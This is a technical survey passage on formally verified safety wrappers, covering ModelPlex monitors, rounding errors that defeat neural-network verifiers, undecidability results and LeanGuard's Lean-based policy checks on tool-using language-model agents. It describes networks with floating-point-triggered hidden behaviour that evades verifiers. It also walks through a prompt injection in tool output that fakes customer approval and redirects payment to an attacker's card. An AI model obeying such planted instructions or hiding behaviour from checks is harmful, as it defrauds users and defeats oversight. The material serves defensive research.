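Their main example is a robot that drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. If d ≥ ε·V, where V is the top speed and ε the longest time between decisions, the controller may choose any speed up to V. Otherwise it must stop. After a proof in KeYmaera X that d never becomes negative, the ModelPlex method derives a controller monitor whose main condition is

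```
(d ≥ ε·V  and  0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)   or   v⁺ = 0
```

where v⁺ is the proposed speed. The model monitor checks that the next decision isn't late and that the new distance is at least v·(ε − t⁺), which is enough for the rest of the cycle, with t⁺ the time since the last decision. This is looser than the exact path, so small deviations don't cause an alarm. KeYmaera X then proves that a loop with both monitors and the stopping fallback is safe around any controller, as long as the model monitor's conditions hold.

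The remaining work uses two other provers:

| Prover | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | The model and the monitored loop are safe in exact arithmetic |
| Isabelle/HOL | A test that comes out true or false with intervals has the same answer for the real numbers |
| HOL4, with CakeML | The program carries out the monitored loop, and the machine code behaves like the program |

The interval version encloses each variable between two 32-bit integers, a lower bound and an upper bound. To add two variables, it adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds separately, and it replaces any result that is too large with a special value for infinity. CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in HOL4 and produces machine code for ARM, x64 and other processors.

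A comparison of intervals returns true, false or unknown. It returns unknown when the intervals overlap so that either answer is possible. If the controller monitor returns false or unknown, the wrapper uses the fallback. If the model monitor returns false or unknown, the program reports a violation, leaves the loop and hands control to unverified recovery code.

The robot measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres. With ε at 220 milliseconds and V at 250 millimetres per second, the product ε·V is 55,000 micrometres, or 5.5 centimetres, and no fractions arise. The CakeML proof also treats each sensor reading as exact. Sums and products of exact integers are exact, so here the intervals matter only if a number becomes too large for 32 bits.

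They would matter more if a designer entered the distance sensor's error of up to 3 centimetres as an interval. A reading of 7 centimetres would then represent a distance between 4 and 10 centimetres, the comparison with 5.5 would be unknown, and the robot would stop. It could drive only at readings of 8.5 centimetres or more. Wide intervals thus make the robot stop early but don't make it unsafe.

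#### What remains trusted

KeYmaera X is largely outside the trusted base, because it exports its proofs and a checker verified in Isabelle/HOL rechecks them. Bohrer and colleagues estimate that their proofs, with around 200,000 steps, would take days to check inside Isabelle/HOL, so they compiled the checker with CakeML. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds to check the robot's proof. It accepts the outside solvers' answers to real-arithmetic questions without proof, so those solvers must still be trusted.

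The cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines together, also remain trusted, as do a small parser and Bohrer and colleagues' manual translation of definitions from one prover to the other. The untrusted controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory, and the drivers must report the true distance and pass on the chosen speed. The machine code can also run out of memory and stop.

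#### Tests on a robot and in simulation

Bohrer and colleagues ran the code on a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller stopped correctly by itself. A faulty one switched to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor took over about 4.6 centimetres away, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and it followed an obstacle that moved away.

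In simulation, small sensor disturbances caused no alarm, but large ones triggered the model monitor, as did an obstacle that deliberately moved towards the robot. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe after these alarms, but one of its captions refers to a collision caused by the environment. The proof allows for either outcome.

The project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, also reports tests in the AirSim simulator and lists two lines of later work. One is a 2019 monitor for ground robots that follow waypoints. The other rebuilds the method on games to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

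### Verified networks that fail when deployed

Interval arithmetic and bit-precise tools account for rounding, but most network verifiers do not. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the region a verifier had declared safe. They found counterexamples to results from two verifiers.

A verifier can round its own calculations carefully and still have this problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounds that contain the network's exact output from bounds that contain the output of the deployed network. They prove that interval analysis and its variants, which guarantee the first, don't guarantee the second, and they claim that every leading verifier they know of falls short. An example from Szász (2025), in slides on this work, adds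 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. At that size, stored numbers are 2 apart, so adding a single 1 has no effect:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The second interval contains the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, but not the result that a device gets if it adds in the first order. A network can turn this difference into a switch with one ReLU unit:

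```
t = (sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1) − 2⁵³
b = max(0, 2 − t)
```

A verifier that uses the second order computes t = 2 and b = 0, so it can rule out any effect of b. A device that uses the first order computes t = 0 and b = 2, and a large weight on b can then change the network's answer completely.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that stays off under the verifier's arithmetic but turns on in deployment. The trigger can be the numerical precision, such as 32 or 64 bits, or the order of additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU. They conclude that no existing verifier is sound for deployed floating-point networks, and that verification has to include the deployment environment.

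These networks are deliberate sabotage. How much danger there is without an attacker is a separate question, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the clearest evidence on it. He tested a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers and makes no rounding errors of its own. It certifies an image if

```
margin > L·ε
```

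where the margin is the winning class's lead over another class, L limits how fast that lead can change, and ε is the largest permitted change to the image. The check has to hold for every other class.

Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained single-precision classifiers, but only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values of ε, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none among the certified test images. He then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant rounds away the finer digits of the signal.

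The altered classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST) classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before the change. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and 24 of those certificates were provably false. The search found 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier (Fashion MNIST) and 370 for a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The true numbers may be higher, because the search doesn't find every violation.

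Murray's repair adds a bound E on the rounding error to the condition, which becomes margin > L·ε + E. The bound covers every image within the permitted distance, and a separate check excludes overflow. The new program rejected all the certificates that he had shown to be false. For the unaltered classifiers, it certified these percentages of test images:

| Classifier | Exact arithmetic | With rounding bound | With measured rounding |
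|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

A double-precision run of the network tightens the bound in the last column. Accounting for rounding weakens the results slightly for two of the classifiers and greatly for the third. This effect disappears in double precision, while in half precision the program certifies nothing.

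Murray proved the theory in Rocq, working with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. About 2,000 lines of unverified Python issue the certificates, so an error in that code could still produce a false certificate.

### What the wrapper's proof has to assume

A proof that relies on a network's contract has to state that contract for the network as it runs on the device. This means specifying the number format, the rounding mode and the mathematical library, and either fixing the order of additions or allowing for every order the hardware might use. The contract also has to exclude overflow and NaN. How the software handles extremely small results matters too. Murray's main theory assumes that the processor keeps them, but TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaces them with 0 in single precision. He extended the theory to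 this case on paper, but not in Rocq.

Integer or fixed-point arithmetic makes some of this easier. Integer addition is associative as long as nothing overflows, so the order of additions doesn't change the result. Rounding can occur only where the program rescales a number, so the error bound covers fewer operations.

The proof for a wrapper with a monitor can leave out the network's arithmetic, because the monitor checks the network's actual output. Safety doesn't depend on whether a strange output comes from training, rounding or sabotage. Only the monitor's few operations need an error bound. For the highway car, with distances of a few hundred metres and double precision, their error is far below a millionth of a metre, so requiring one extra millimetre of gap would cover it.

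## Undecidable obligations

For some classes of obligation, no program can succeed every time. A tactic can also fail because its search is too limited, which a better program could fix. For example, `nlinarith` misses proofs that need a product it didn't try, and `interval` stops after a fixed number of splits.

### Undecidable, unprovable and too costly

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm, given any question in the class, always stops with the right answer. If no such algorithm exists, the class is undecidable.

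The best-known undecidable class is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing published the underlying result in 1936. The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H could decide this for every program and input. One could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p, uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code, and loops forever if p stops but stops if p doesn't. Given its own code, D would stop exactly if it doesn't stop, so H can't exist.

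No single yes-or-no question is undecidable in this sense, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

Logicians also call a single statement undecidable if a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose a wrapper caps the steering command but also searches, proof by proof, for a contradiction in the usual axioms of set theory, and removes the cap if it finds one. Assume the axioms prove nothing false, so they are consistent and the cap stays on forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the cap stays on. They also can't prove that the cap comes off, because that is false.

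For every reasonable set of axioms, some true statement of the form "program p never stops" cannot be proved. Suppose some axioms proved this statement for every program that never stops, and for no others. We could then decide whether any program p stops by running it while searching for a proof that it never stops, because either p would stop or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

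A decidable class of obligations can still take too long to check in practice. Whether a ReLU network can violate a linear contract is decidable, because a program can try every combination of active and inactive units. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can check a violation quickly when given a list of the active units. No fast algorithm for finding violations is known, and one would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

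Even the halting problem is decidable for a real computer that receives no input while it runs. Its memory is finite, so the program either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

### Which obligations have an algorithm

The table below includes hybrid automata, which are systems that switch between finitely many modes, each with its own differential equations.

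| Class of questions | Algorithm for every case? | Result | Example in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials over the real numbers | Yes | Tarski, 1940s | Braking distances |
| One call of a ReLU network, with a linear contract | Yes | Splitting on every unit leaves linear problems | The car's contract |
| Polynomial equations over the integers | No | Matiyasevich, 1970 | Products of unlimited counters |
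| Real numbers with sine | No | Richardson, 1968, and successors | Steering angles |
| Real numbers with exp | Unknown; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Macintyre and Wilkie, 1996 | Drug concentrations |
| Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state | No | Henzinger and others, 1995 | Switching to a fallback |
| What an arbitrary program outputs | No | Rice, 1953 | Any wrapper code |

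By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its outputs have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. One example is whether the output always stays between −1 and 1. For any program p, we can write a wrapper that runs p and then outputs 5. This wrapper leaves the range exactly when p halts, so an algorithm that checked the range for all wrappers would decide the halting problem.

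It can be much harder to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in the integers than in the real numbers. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has an obvious real solution, with x the cube root of 42 and y and z both 0, but nobody knew whether it had an integer solution until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one with 17-digit numbers. Matiyasevich completed a proof that for every program there is a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program stops.

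Sine lets a formula about real numbers define the integers. The formula can define π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0, and sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer. An algorithm that decided all statements about real numbers with sine would therefore also decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution. This undecidability argument requires sines of arbitrarily large numbers, so it doesn't apply to a wrapper that only takes the sine of angles between −π and π.

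The function exp never repeats its values, so it can't pick out the integers this way. The difficulty with exp is deciding whether an expression is exactly 0. If it isn't, computing enough digits will show that, but if it is, the digits are zeros forever and computing more of them never confirms it. Schanuel's conjecture would limit when such expressions can equal 0. Under the conjecture, if no linear equation with rational coefficients relates n numbers, then at least n of those numbers and their exponentials are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if the conjecture is true, there is an algorithm for deciding statements about the real numbers with exp.

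### Networks with sigmoid and tanh units

Some networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU, such as tanh or the sigmoid, σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1). Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected the verification of such networks to the open question about exp:

```
Some algorithm can verify every network with
ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units
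if and only if
some algorithm can decide every statement
about the real numbers with exp.
```

NLReLU is a less common activation function, ln(max(0, x) + 1). Verifying a network here means deciding whether some input and its output together satisfy a given condition, such as violating the contract.

One direction is a translation. Suppose we have an algorithm for exp and want to know whether σ(x) can reach 0.7 for x between 0 and 1. We replace the sigmoid with a new variable y and an equation:

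```
there are x and y with  0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  y ≥ 0.7
and  (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x)
```

The answer is yes, since σ(1) is about 0.73. Similar equations replace tanh and NLReLU, and each unit in a network gets its own equation.

The other direction starts from an algorithm for networks and has to express multiplication and exp with it. A network can multiply a variable only by a constant, so Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they use three more variables:

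```
x = σ(a),   x = tanh(b),   c = NLReLU(x)
ln(x) = a − 2b + c
```

For x = 0.5, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and c is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. We can then use the logarithm to define multiplication, because for positive numbers z = xy holds exactly when ln(z) = ln(x) + ln(y). Negative numbers need a few extra cases. We can also use the logarithm to define exp, since y = exp(x) means the same as x = ln(y).

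The remaining obstacle is that a network query can only express that suitable values exist, whereas a statement about exp can mix "for all" and "there exists". Every such statement has an equivalent with only "there exists", but nobody knows how to compute it in general. Isac and colleagues therefore use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to compute the equivalent for statements about this function, and that an algorithm for deciding those statements would also give one for exp.

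The second direction depends on NLReLU, which Isac and colleagues hope to remove. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, an algorithm for exp would be enough but might not be necessary. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents the theorem with the same four functions and still describes the question about exp as open.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Verisig* that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. They also proved decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, under conditions they call mild. One condition is that exp(b) is rational for every bias b, the constant a unit adds to its weighted sum. A stored network has rational biases, and exp of a nonzero rational number is always irrational, so the theorem covers an ordinary network only after small changes to its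 biases. The limits on the network's inputs have to meet a similar condition.

Isac and colleagues also proved that every verification question with linear conditions on the outputs reduces to a simpler one, called reachability: can a slightly larger network, with a single output, produce a value of at least 0? To combine the conditions y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, for example, the larger network computes

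```
−max(0, −y1) − max(0, −y2)
```

This is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. A strict inequality needs an additional input ε, greater than 0 and at most 1. For the antibiotic device, C + 0.0415·D > 30 becomes C + 0.0415·D ≥ 30 + ε. Daggitt and colleagues would still have needed their workaround for Marabou with this encoding, because ε itself has to be strictly positive. According to Isac and colleagues, earlier work had shown that reachability is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU units if the answer may be wrong by a small tolerance.

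### Networks in a loop

These results concern a single call of the network. A controller calls its network repeatedly, and Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability is then undecidable even for ReLU networks. Their proof starts from a simple machine with two counters, whose program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The halting problem is undecidable for such machines.

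Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that simulates one step of a two-counter machine. Its inputs are the line number and the two counters, and its outputs are their values one step later. A ReLU unit can subtract 1 from a counter n without going below 0 by computing max(0, n − 1), and a few units can test whether the machine is at a given line. The device around the network only feeds the outputs back in. The system reaches the state "last line" exactly when the machine halts. Since halting is undecidable for two-counter machines, no algorithm decides reachability for all such systems. Six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough for this construction.

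For many simple devices, including linear models of adaptive cruise control, the problem is at least semi-decidable. An algorithm will eventually find any reachable bad state, but it may run forever if the system is safe.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that a ReLU network run in a loop needs only four units per layer to simulate any computer program. Verifying such a network is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. With a limit, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against the number of steps. When running time is measured against the number of digits in the limit, which is only seven for a million steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, a much harder class, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

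Both constructions need exact numbers with unlimited precision. Bournez and colleagues store a program's memory in the base-4 digits of a number between 0 and 1, and a double-precision number holds only about 26 such digits. Their network also multiplies small differences by 4 each time it moves to the next digit. They expect verification to be easier for networks that never amplify differences, but they haven't proved it.

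### Why undecidability doesn't rule out a proof

These theorems show that no algorithm decides safety for every program, or for every network in a loop. A wrapper with its learned controller belongs to such a class, but an algorithm may still be able to tell whether that particular wrapper is safe, and someone may still be able to prove it.

The first conclusion doesn't follow, because a wrapper is a single instance, and an undecidable class can contain any number of easy instances. For example, a program that always outputs 0 obviously keeps its output between −1 and 1. The second conclusion doesn't follow either, because people can find proofs without a general algorithm. The car in the cross-wind has a network in a loop with no time limit, yet its safety follows from an invariant and a few lines of linear arithmetic.

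Some wrappers can be safe without having a proof, like the one that searches set theory for a contradiction, but this is an obstacle only if the code is fixed in advance. A virus scanner has to judge whatever code arrives, including code written to deceive it, whereas the author of a wrapper can change the code. Deleting the search makes the cap easy to verify. Similarly, a loop that polls a sensor until it gets a reading may never end. If the wrapper instead tries three times and then uses the fallback, the loop always ends, and the proof is trivial.

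This freedom doesn't extend to the learned controller, since training doesn't optimize the weights to be easy to reason about. If a network verifier can't establish the controller's contract, the author can still add a monitor.

These theorems imply that no tactic can settle every goal in an undecidable class. A failed search doesn't show whether the goal is true. The goal may be false, it may have a proof that the search would have found a minute later, or it may be true but unprovable from the axioms. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because if someone could calculate a time after which failure meant the goal was false, the class would be decidable.

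### Ways round and their costs

An author can restrict the language. Agda and Rocq normally accept a recursive function only if it passes a check that it always ends, usually because each call has a smaller argument than the last. This check also rejects some harmless functions. For example, it would reject a loop that halves even numbers and replaces odd numbers n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The loop has reached 1 from every positive starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does. To use it, the programmer would have to add a limit, such as 1,000 rounds.

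Obligations can also be restricted to polynomial formulas over the real numbers, which are decidable by Tarski's theorem. For x between 0 and 1, sin(x) lies between x − x³/6 and x, so a proof can replace sin(x) with a variable and show that the claim holds for every value between these polynomials. The replacement loses accuracy. At x = 1 the upper bound is about 0.16 too high, and a claim with a smaller margin than that needs polynomials of higher degree.

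A person can also supply the invariant. No algorithm finds an invariant for every safe system, but checking a proposed one is often decidable, as it was for the car. Proposing an invariant takes human work, and a failed check doesn't show whether the system is safe.

Safety is undecidable for systems with nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller, so *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses reachability analysis that overestimates the set of states the system can reach. As a result, the tool may report a possible crash that can't happen.

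#### Relaxation by a small δ

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, change the question slightly instead. Their method looks for values that satisfy a formula, such as a violation of a safety claim. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": no values satisfy the formula.
- "δ-sat": some values satisfy the formula after every condition has been loosened by δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ, for example.

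If both answers are correct, the solver may return either. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always return a correct answer if every variable has a bounded range and a program can compute the functions to any accuracy. Sine, exp and the solutions of many differential equations qualify.

The dosing example shows how the algorithm works. Let f(t) be exp(−3.5·t) − exp(−4.5·t), and suppose we want to prove the bound f(t) < 0.0923 for t between 0 and 1 by ruling out f(t) ≥ 0.0923. In this range, f changes by no more than t does. With δ = 0.00004, the algorithm can compute f at points 0.00001 apart, where neighbouring values differ by at most δ/4. It returns "δ-sat" if any computed value reaches the threshold 0.0923 − δ/2, and "unsat" otherwise. The largest computed value, like the true maximum, is about 0.09221. This is below the threshold of 0.09228, so the answer is "unsat" and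 the bound is proved. With δ = 0.001 the threshold falls to 0.0918, and the answer is "δ-sat" although the bound is true.

This took about 100,000 points for one variable. Six variables with the same spacing would need about 10³⁰, so practical solvers split intervals instead. The relaxed problem is still NP-complete for formulas with exp and sine. Bournez and colleagues prove that a relaxed problem of this kind is NP-complete for networks with sigmoid or tanh units, even with only six units per layer.

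An "unsat" answer is as good as an exact one, provided the solver is correct. Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is useful too, because a system that a tiny disturbance makes unsafe is hardly safe in practice. That is reasonable when δ corresponds to something physical, such as a sensor error. But δ loosens the conditions in the formula, and some true claims hold with no margin. The claim exp(x) ≥ 1 + x is true, but its two sides are equal at x = 0, so "δ-sat" is a correct answer for every δ.

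The companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), extends the method to formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists". It also proves that dropping either the bounded ranges or δ makes the general problem undecidable again. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether a chosen δ is small enough to leave the truth of a formula unchanged.

#### Checks at run time

A wrapper can also check a property at run time, when the values are known. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will finish, but a timer can show whether a particular run has finished within 10 milliseconds, and the wrapper can use the fallback if it hasn't. A monitor can check a safety condition in the same way. Both checks find faults only while the device is running, and both need a safe fallback.

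### How Vehicle separates Booleans from propositions

When Vehicle's compiler sorts expressions into Booleans and propositions, the question is narrower than decidability: can the proof assistant itself compute the answer? Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a network f and three definitions:

```
neg b   =  not b
calc x  =  if neg (x ≤ 0) then 0 else 1
safe    =  neg (forall x . calc x ≤ f x)
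```

In `calc`, `neg` has to work on Booleans, because it is in the condition of an "if". In `safe`, it has to work on propositions, because it applies to a claim about every x, and Agda can't compute whether that claim is true.

The compiler finds this out in three steps:

1. It replaces each logical operation with a version that could be of either kind, and treats the choice as an unknown.
2. It runs the ordinary type-checker, which solves for the unknowns. The "if" forces one use of `neg` to be Boolean, and the "forall" forces the other to be a proposition. The definition of `neg` leaves the choice open, so the type-checker turns it into a parameter.
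3. It makes a separate copy of `neg` for each kind, called `negBool` and `negProp`.

If a user writes a "forall" inside the condition of an "if", no choice works, and the compiler is meant to report an error instead of producing code that the proof assistant would reject.

An expression that becomes a proposition may still be decidable. If f is a ReLU network, an algorithm can decide the claim in `safe` by splitting on every unit. Agda can compute x ≤ 0 because Vehicle translates real numbers to rationals in its Agda output. If a real number were given only as an endless series of digits, the comparison might never finish, since a number slightly above 0 can begin with any number of zeros.

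Imandra needs no such sorting, because it represents every proposition as a Boolean function that it can run. Some propositions are still undecidable. Daggitt and colleagues describe Imandra's search for counterexamples as complete in a precise sense, but the search is only a semi-decision procedure, so it may run forever on a true claim.

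## Policy checks around tool-using language models

A language-model agent acts through tools by writing structured requests, called tool calls, that conventional code carries out. For example, a call might exchange an item in an order and charge the price difference to a certain card. A wrapper between the model and the tools can check each call against a policy and refuse the calls that break it. The wrapper resembles the monitor on the highway car, but its policy contains little arithmetic. A shop's rules are mostly about who owns the order, whether the agent looked it up before changing it, and whether the agent has already used the customer's approval.

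An engineer can add a metre of margin to a distance limit, but a check on who owns an order has no equivalent, because the order either belongs to the customer or doesn't. Rules about the sequence of events also depend on more than the present state. The highway monitor needs only current positions and speeds, but a refund request can be right the first time and wrong when repeated, so this wrapper must record past events. Its fallback is simpler than the car's, because it can usually just refuse the call.

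The proof also has a different purpose from the one that came with the water tank's test, which showed that the tank never overflows. A shop's rule is usually itself a requirement, so the main thing left to prove is that the code applies the rules correctly.

### Rules as Lean programs

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a wrapper of this kind whose policies are Lean programs. The language model issues ordinary tool calls and never writes Lean itself. The wrapper intercepts each call before it reaches the tool. Application-specific code, called an adapter, reads the relevant database entries and turns them into facts for the policy. The wrapper also keeps a journal of earlier events.

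The basic conditions are functions such as "this order belongs to the logged-in customer". They are ordinary Lean definitions, so the wrapper can run the same code that the proofs are about. Three operators build conditions on the journal:

```
PREVIOUS p    p held at the preceding event
ONCE p        p held at some event in the journal
SINCE p q     q held at some event in the journal,
              and p has held at every event after it
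```

A policy author can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern one customer, conversation or order. Without the limit to one order, the condition "the agent read the order before changing it" could be true even if the agent had read only a different order.

The conditions go into three kinds of rule. A permit marks a class of calls as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks a call outright. The wrapper allows a call exactly when

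```
at least one applicable permit holds,
every applicable requirement holds,
no applicable forbid holds, and
all of them evaluate without an error.
```

A call with no permit therefore fails by default, and a broad permit can't override a requirement.

The last line deals with missing data. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order's status is not "refunded", and the status is missing from the database. If the wrapper treated "the status is 'refunded'" as false, the negation would be true and the refund would go through. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call.

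### An exchange request, step by step

In Sankar and colleagues' main example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. An attacker has planted a note, known as a prompt injection, in the output of one of the agent's tools. The note contains a false statement that the customer has already approved and an instruction to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without a guard, the agent follows the note and never asks the customer.

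With LeanGuard, the call goes through the following steps, assuming the customer has logged in and the agent has looked up the order.

1. The adapter reads the database. The order belongs to the customer and its status is "delivered", as an exchange requires, but the gift card isn't on the customer's account.
2. The wrapper evaluates the rules. The permit holds, and so do the requirements on login, ownership, status and the earlier lookup. The payment requirement fails. The confirmation requirement fails too, because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence and the wrapper has no confirmation on record.
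3. The wrapper refuses the call and returns the names of the failed rules, with a hint to ask the customer.
4. The customer sees the corrected exchange, with a payment method from the account, on a screen that the model doesn't control, and confirms it. The wrapper stores the confirmation together with the exact action, its arguments, the order, the details on the screen and a fingerprint of the relevant database entries.
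5. The agent issues the corrected call, and every requirement holds. The wrapper first writes in its journal that it is sending the call, and only then runs the tool.

The order of the two actions in step 5 matters. If the shop's server carries out the exchange but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again. A wrapper that recorded only successful calls would then allow a second exchange. LeanGuard treats a call with an unknown outcome as still in progress, so it rejects the retry. It would also reject a call if the agent had changed the payment method after the customer confirmed, because the arguments would no longer match the stored ones.

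### One theorem for every call

An error in the code that evaluates SINCE could let forbidden calls through even if every rule were right. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the policy language a second time, independently of the evaluator, in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. Temporal logic usually describes the future, with operators such as "next", "finally" and "until", so they list the journal from the newest event to the oldest. Moving forward along the list then means going back in time, and PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "finally", and SINCE p q becomes "p until q".

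As an example, take the condition that a customer has logged in and hasn't logged out since, and this journal, with the newest event first:

```
look up order,   log in,   log out
```

By the logical definition, the condition holds if some position in the list has a login and no earlier position has a logout. The second position qualifies. An evaluator can find the same answer by checking the events in order. It skips the lookup, which is neither a login nor a logout, then reaches the login and returns "true". If the last two events were swapped, it would reach the logout first and return "false".

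Now suppose a programming slip made the evaluator stop one event before the end of the list. It would overlook a login that was the very first event in the journal. The two definitions would disagree about that journal, so nobody could prove this theorem:

```
for every formula and every journal:
the evaluator returns true exactly when
the journal satisfies the formula in LeanLTL
```

Sankar and colleagues proved LeanGuard correct for single formulas and then for the complete decision, including how it handles errors. Therefore, whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the policy as the logic defines it.

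The theorem covers every policy and every journal, so one proof is enough, as with the soundness theorem of a normaliser. Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy. After that, the wrapper only runs the evaluator, so the customer doesn't wait for a proof search. A script rejects any exported theorem that depends on a placeholder or a nonstandard axiom. The theorem is about the evaluator as a Lean function, so Lean's compiler remains in the trusted base.

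### Forbidden calls and completed tasks

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Their policies for the three businesses contain 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks.

Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Of these calls, 17 broke a rule about the order of events, 14 didn't fit the current state of the database and 3 broke an outright prohibition, with one call counted in two of these groups. The true number may be higher, because replaying a recorded run can't establish whether the customer had agreed. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, and the wrapper stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs.

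No forbidden calls took effect with LeanGuard because its wrapper sends only calls that its rules allow, and the replay checks calls against the same rules. Among runs with two other guards, forbidden calls took effect in 1.6 per cent with ToolSafe and 2.6 per cent with Progent, compared with 2.0 per cent of runs without a guard. This comparison is limited because neither tool was enforcing LeanGuard's rules.

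The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a guard and 68.9 per cent when LeanGuard only refused calls. When it also returned the failed rule and a hint, they completed 70.9 per cent, and chance could explain the difference between that and the unguarded rate. The loss was larger in the shop, where success fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent even with hints, while success rose slightly in the other two businesses. One possible reason is that LeanGuard let the agent modify each order only once, a stricter rule than the benchmark's own policy. This rule contributed to 158 refusals.

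The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. An attack is direct if the malicious instruction is in the request to the agent, and indirect if it is in data that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change any. The table shows percentages for all seven applications in the test and for four of them separately:

| | Ordinary tasks solved, no guard | Ordinary tasks solved, LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeed, no guard | Direct attacks that succeed, LeanGuard |
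|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1 | 12.5 | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Phone company | 75.1 | 75.3 | 55.1 | 2.4 |
| Customer service | 71.1 | 29.0 | 72.4 | 7.2 |
| Travel | 66.6 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| Medical | 45.9 | 0.3 | 53.8 | 14.2 |

Indirect attacks fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent over all seven applications.

The travel agent stopped every direct attack, but it also failed every ordinary task, because it wasn't allowed to book anything for anyone. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary tasks without the guard that they did not solve with it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard had refused to register a patient, and another 810 needed a change that nobody had authorised. The phone company's results give a better idea of the protection, since its ordinary tasks rarely change any data. For the same reason, they don't show how well LeanGuard would separate legitimate changes from malicious ones if the policy allowed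 some changes. The percentages exclude the runs that ended without a verdict, 1,336 without the guard and 1,832 with it.

### Proved repairs

Some refused calls need only a small edit. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the policy would refuse that call but allow one for 40. LeanGuard includes a tactic that tries up to 32 such edits in order of preference. For each, it uses direct computation and Lean's `grind` to look for a proof that the policy allows the edited call. The policy author also has to define which edits preserve the user's intention, since spending 40 is right only if the task allows a smaller amount.

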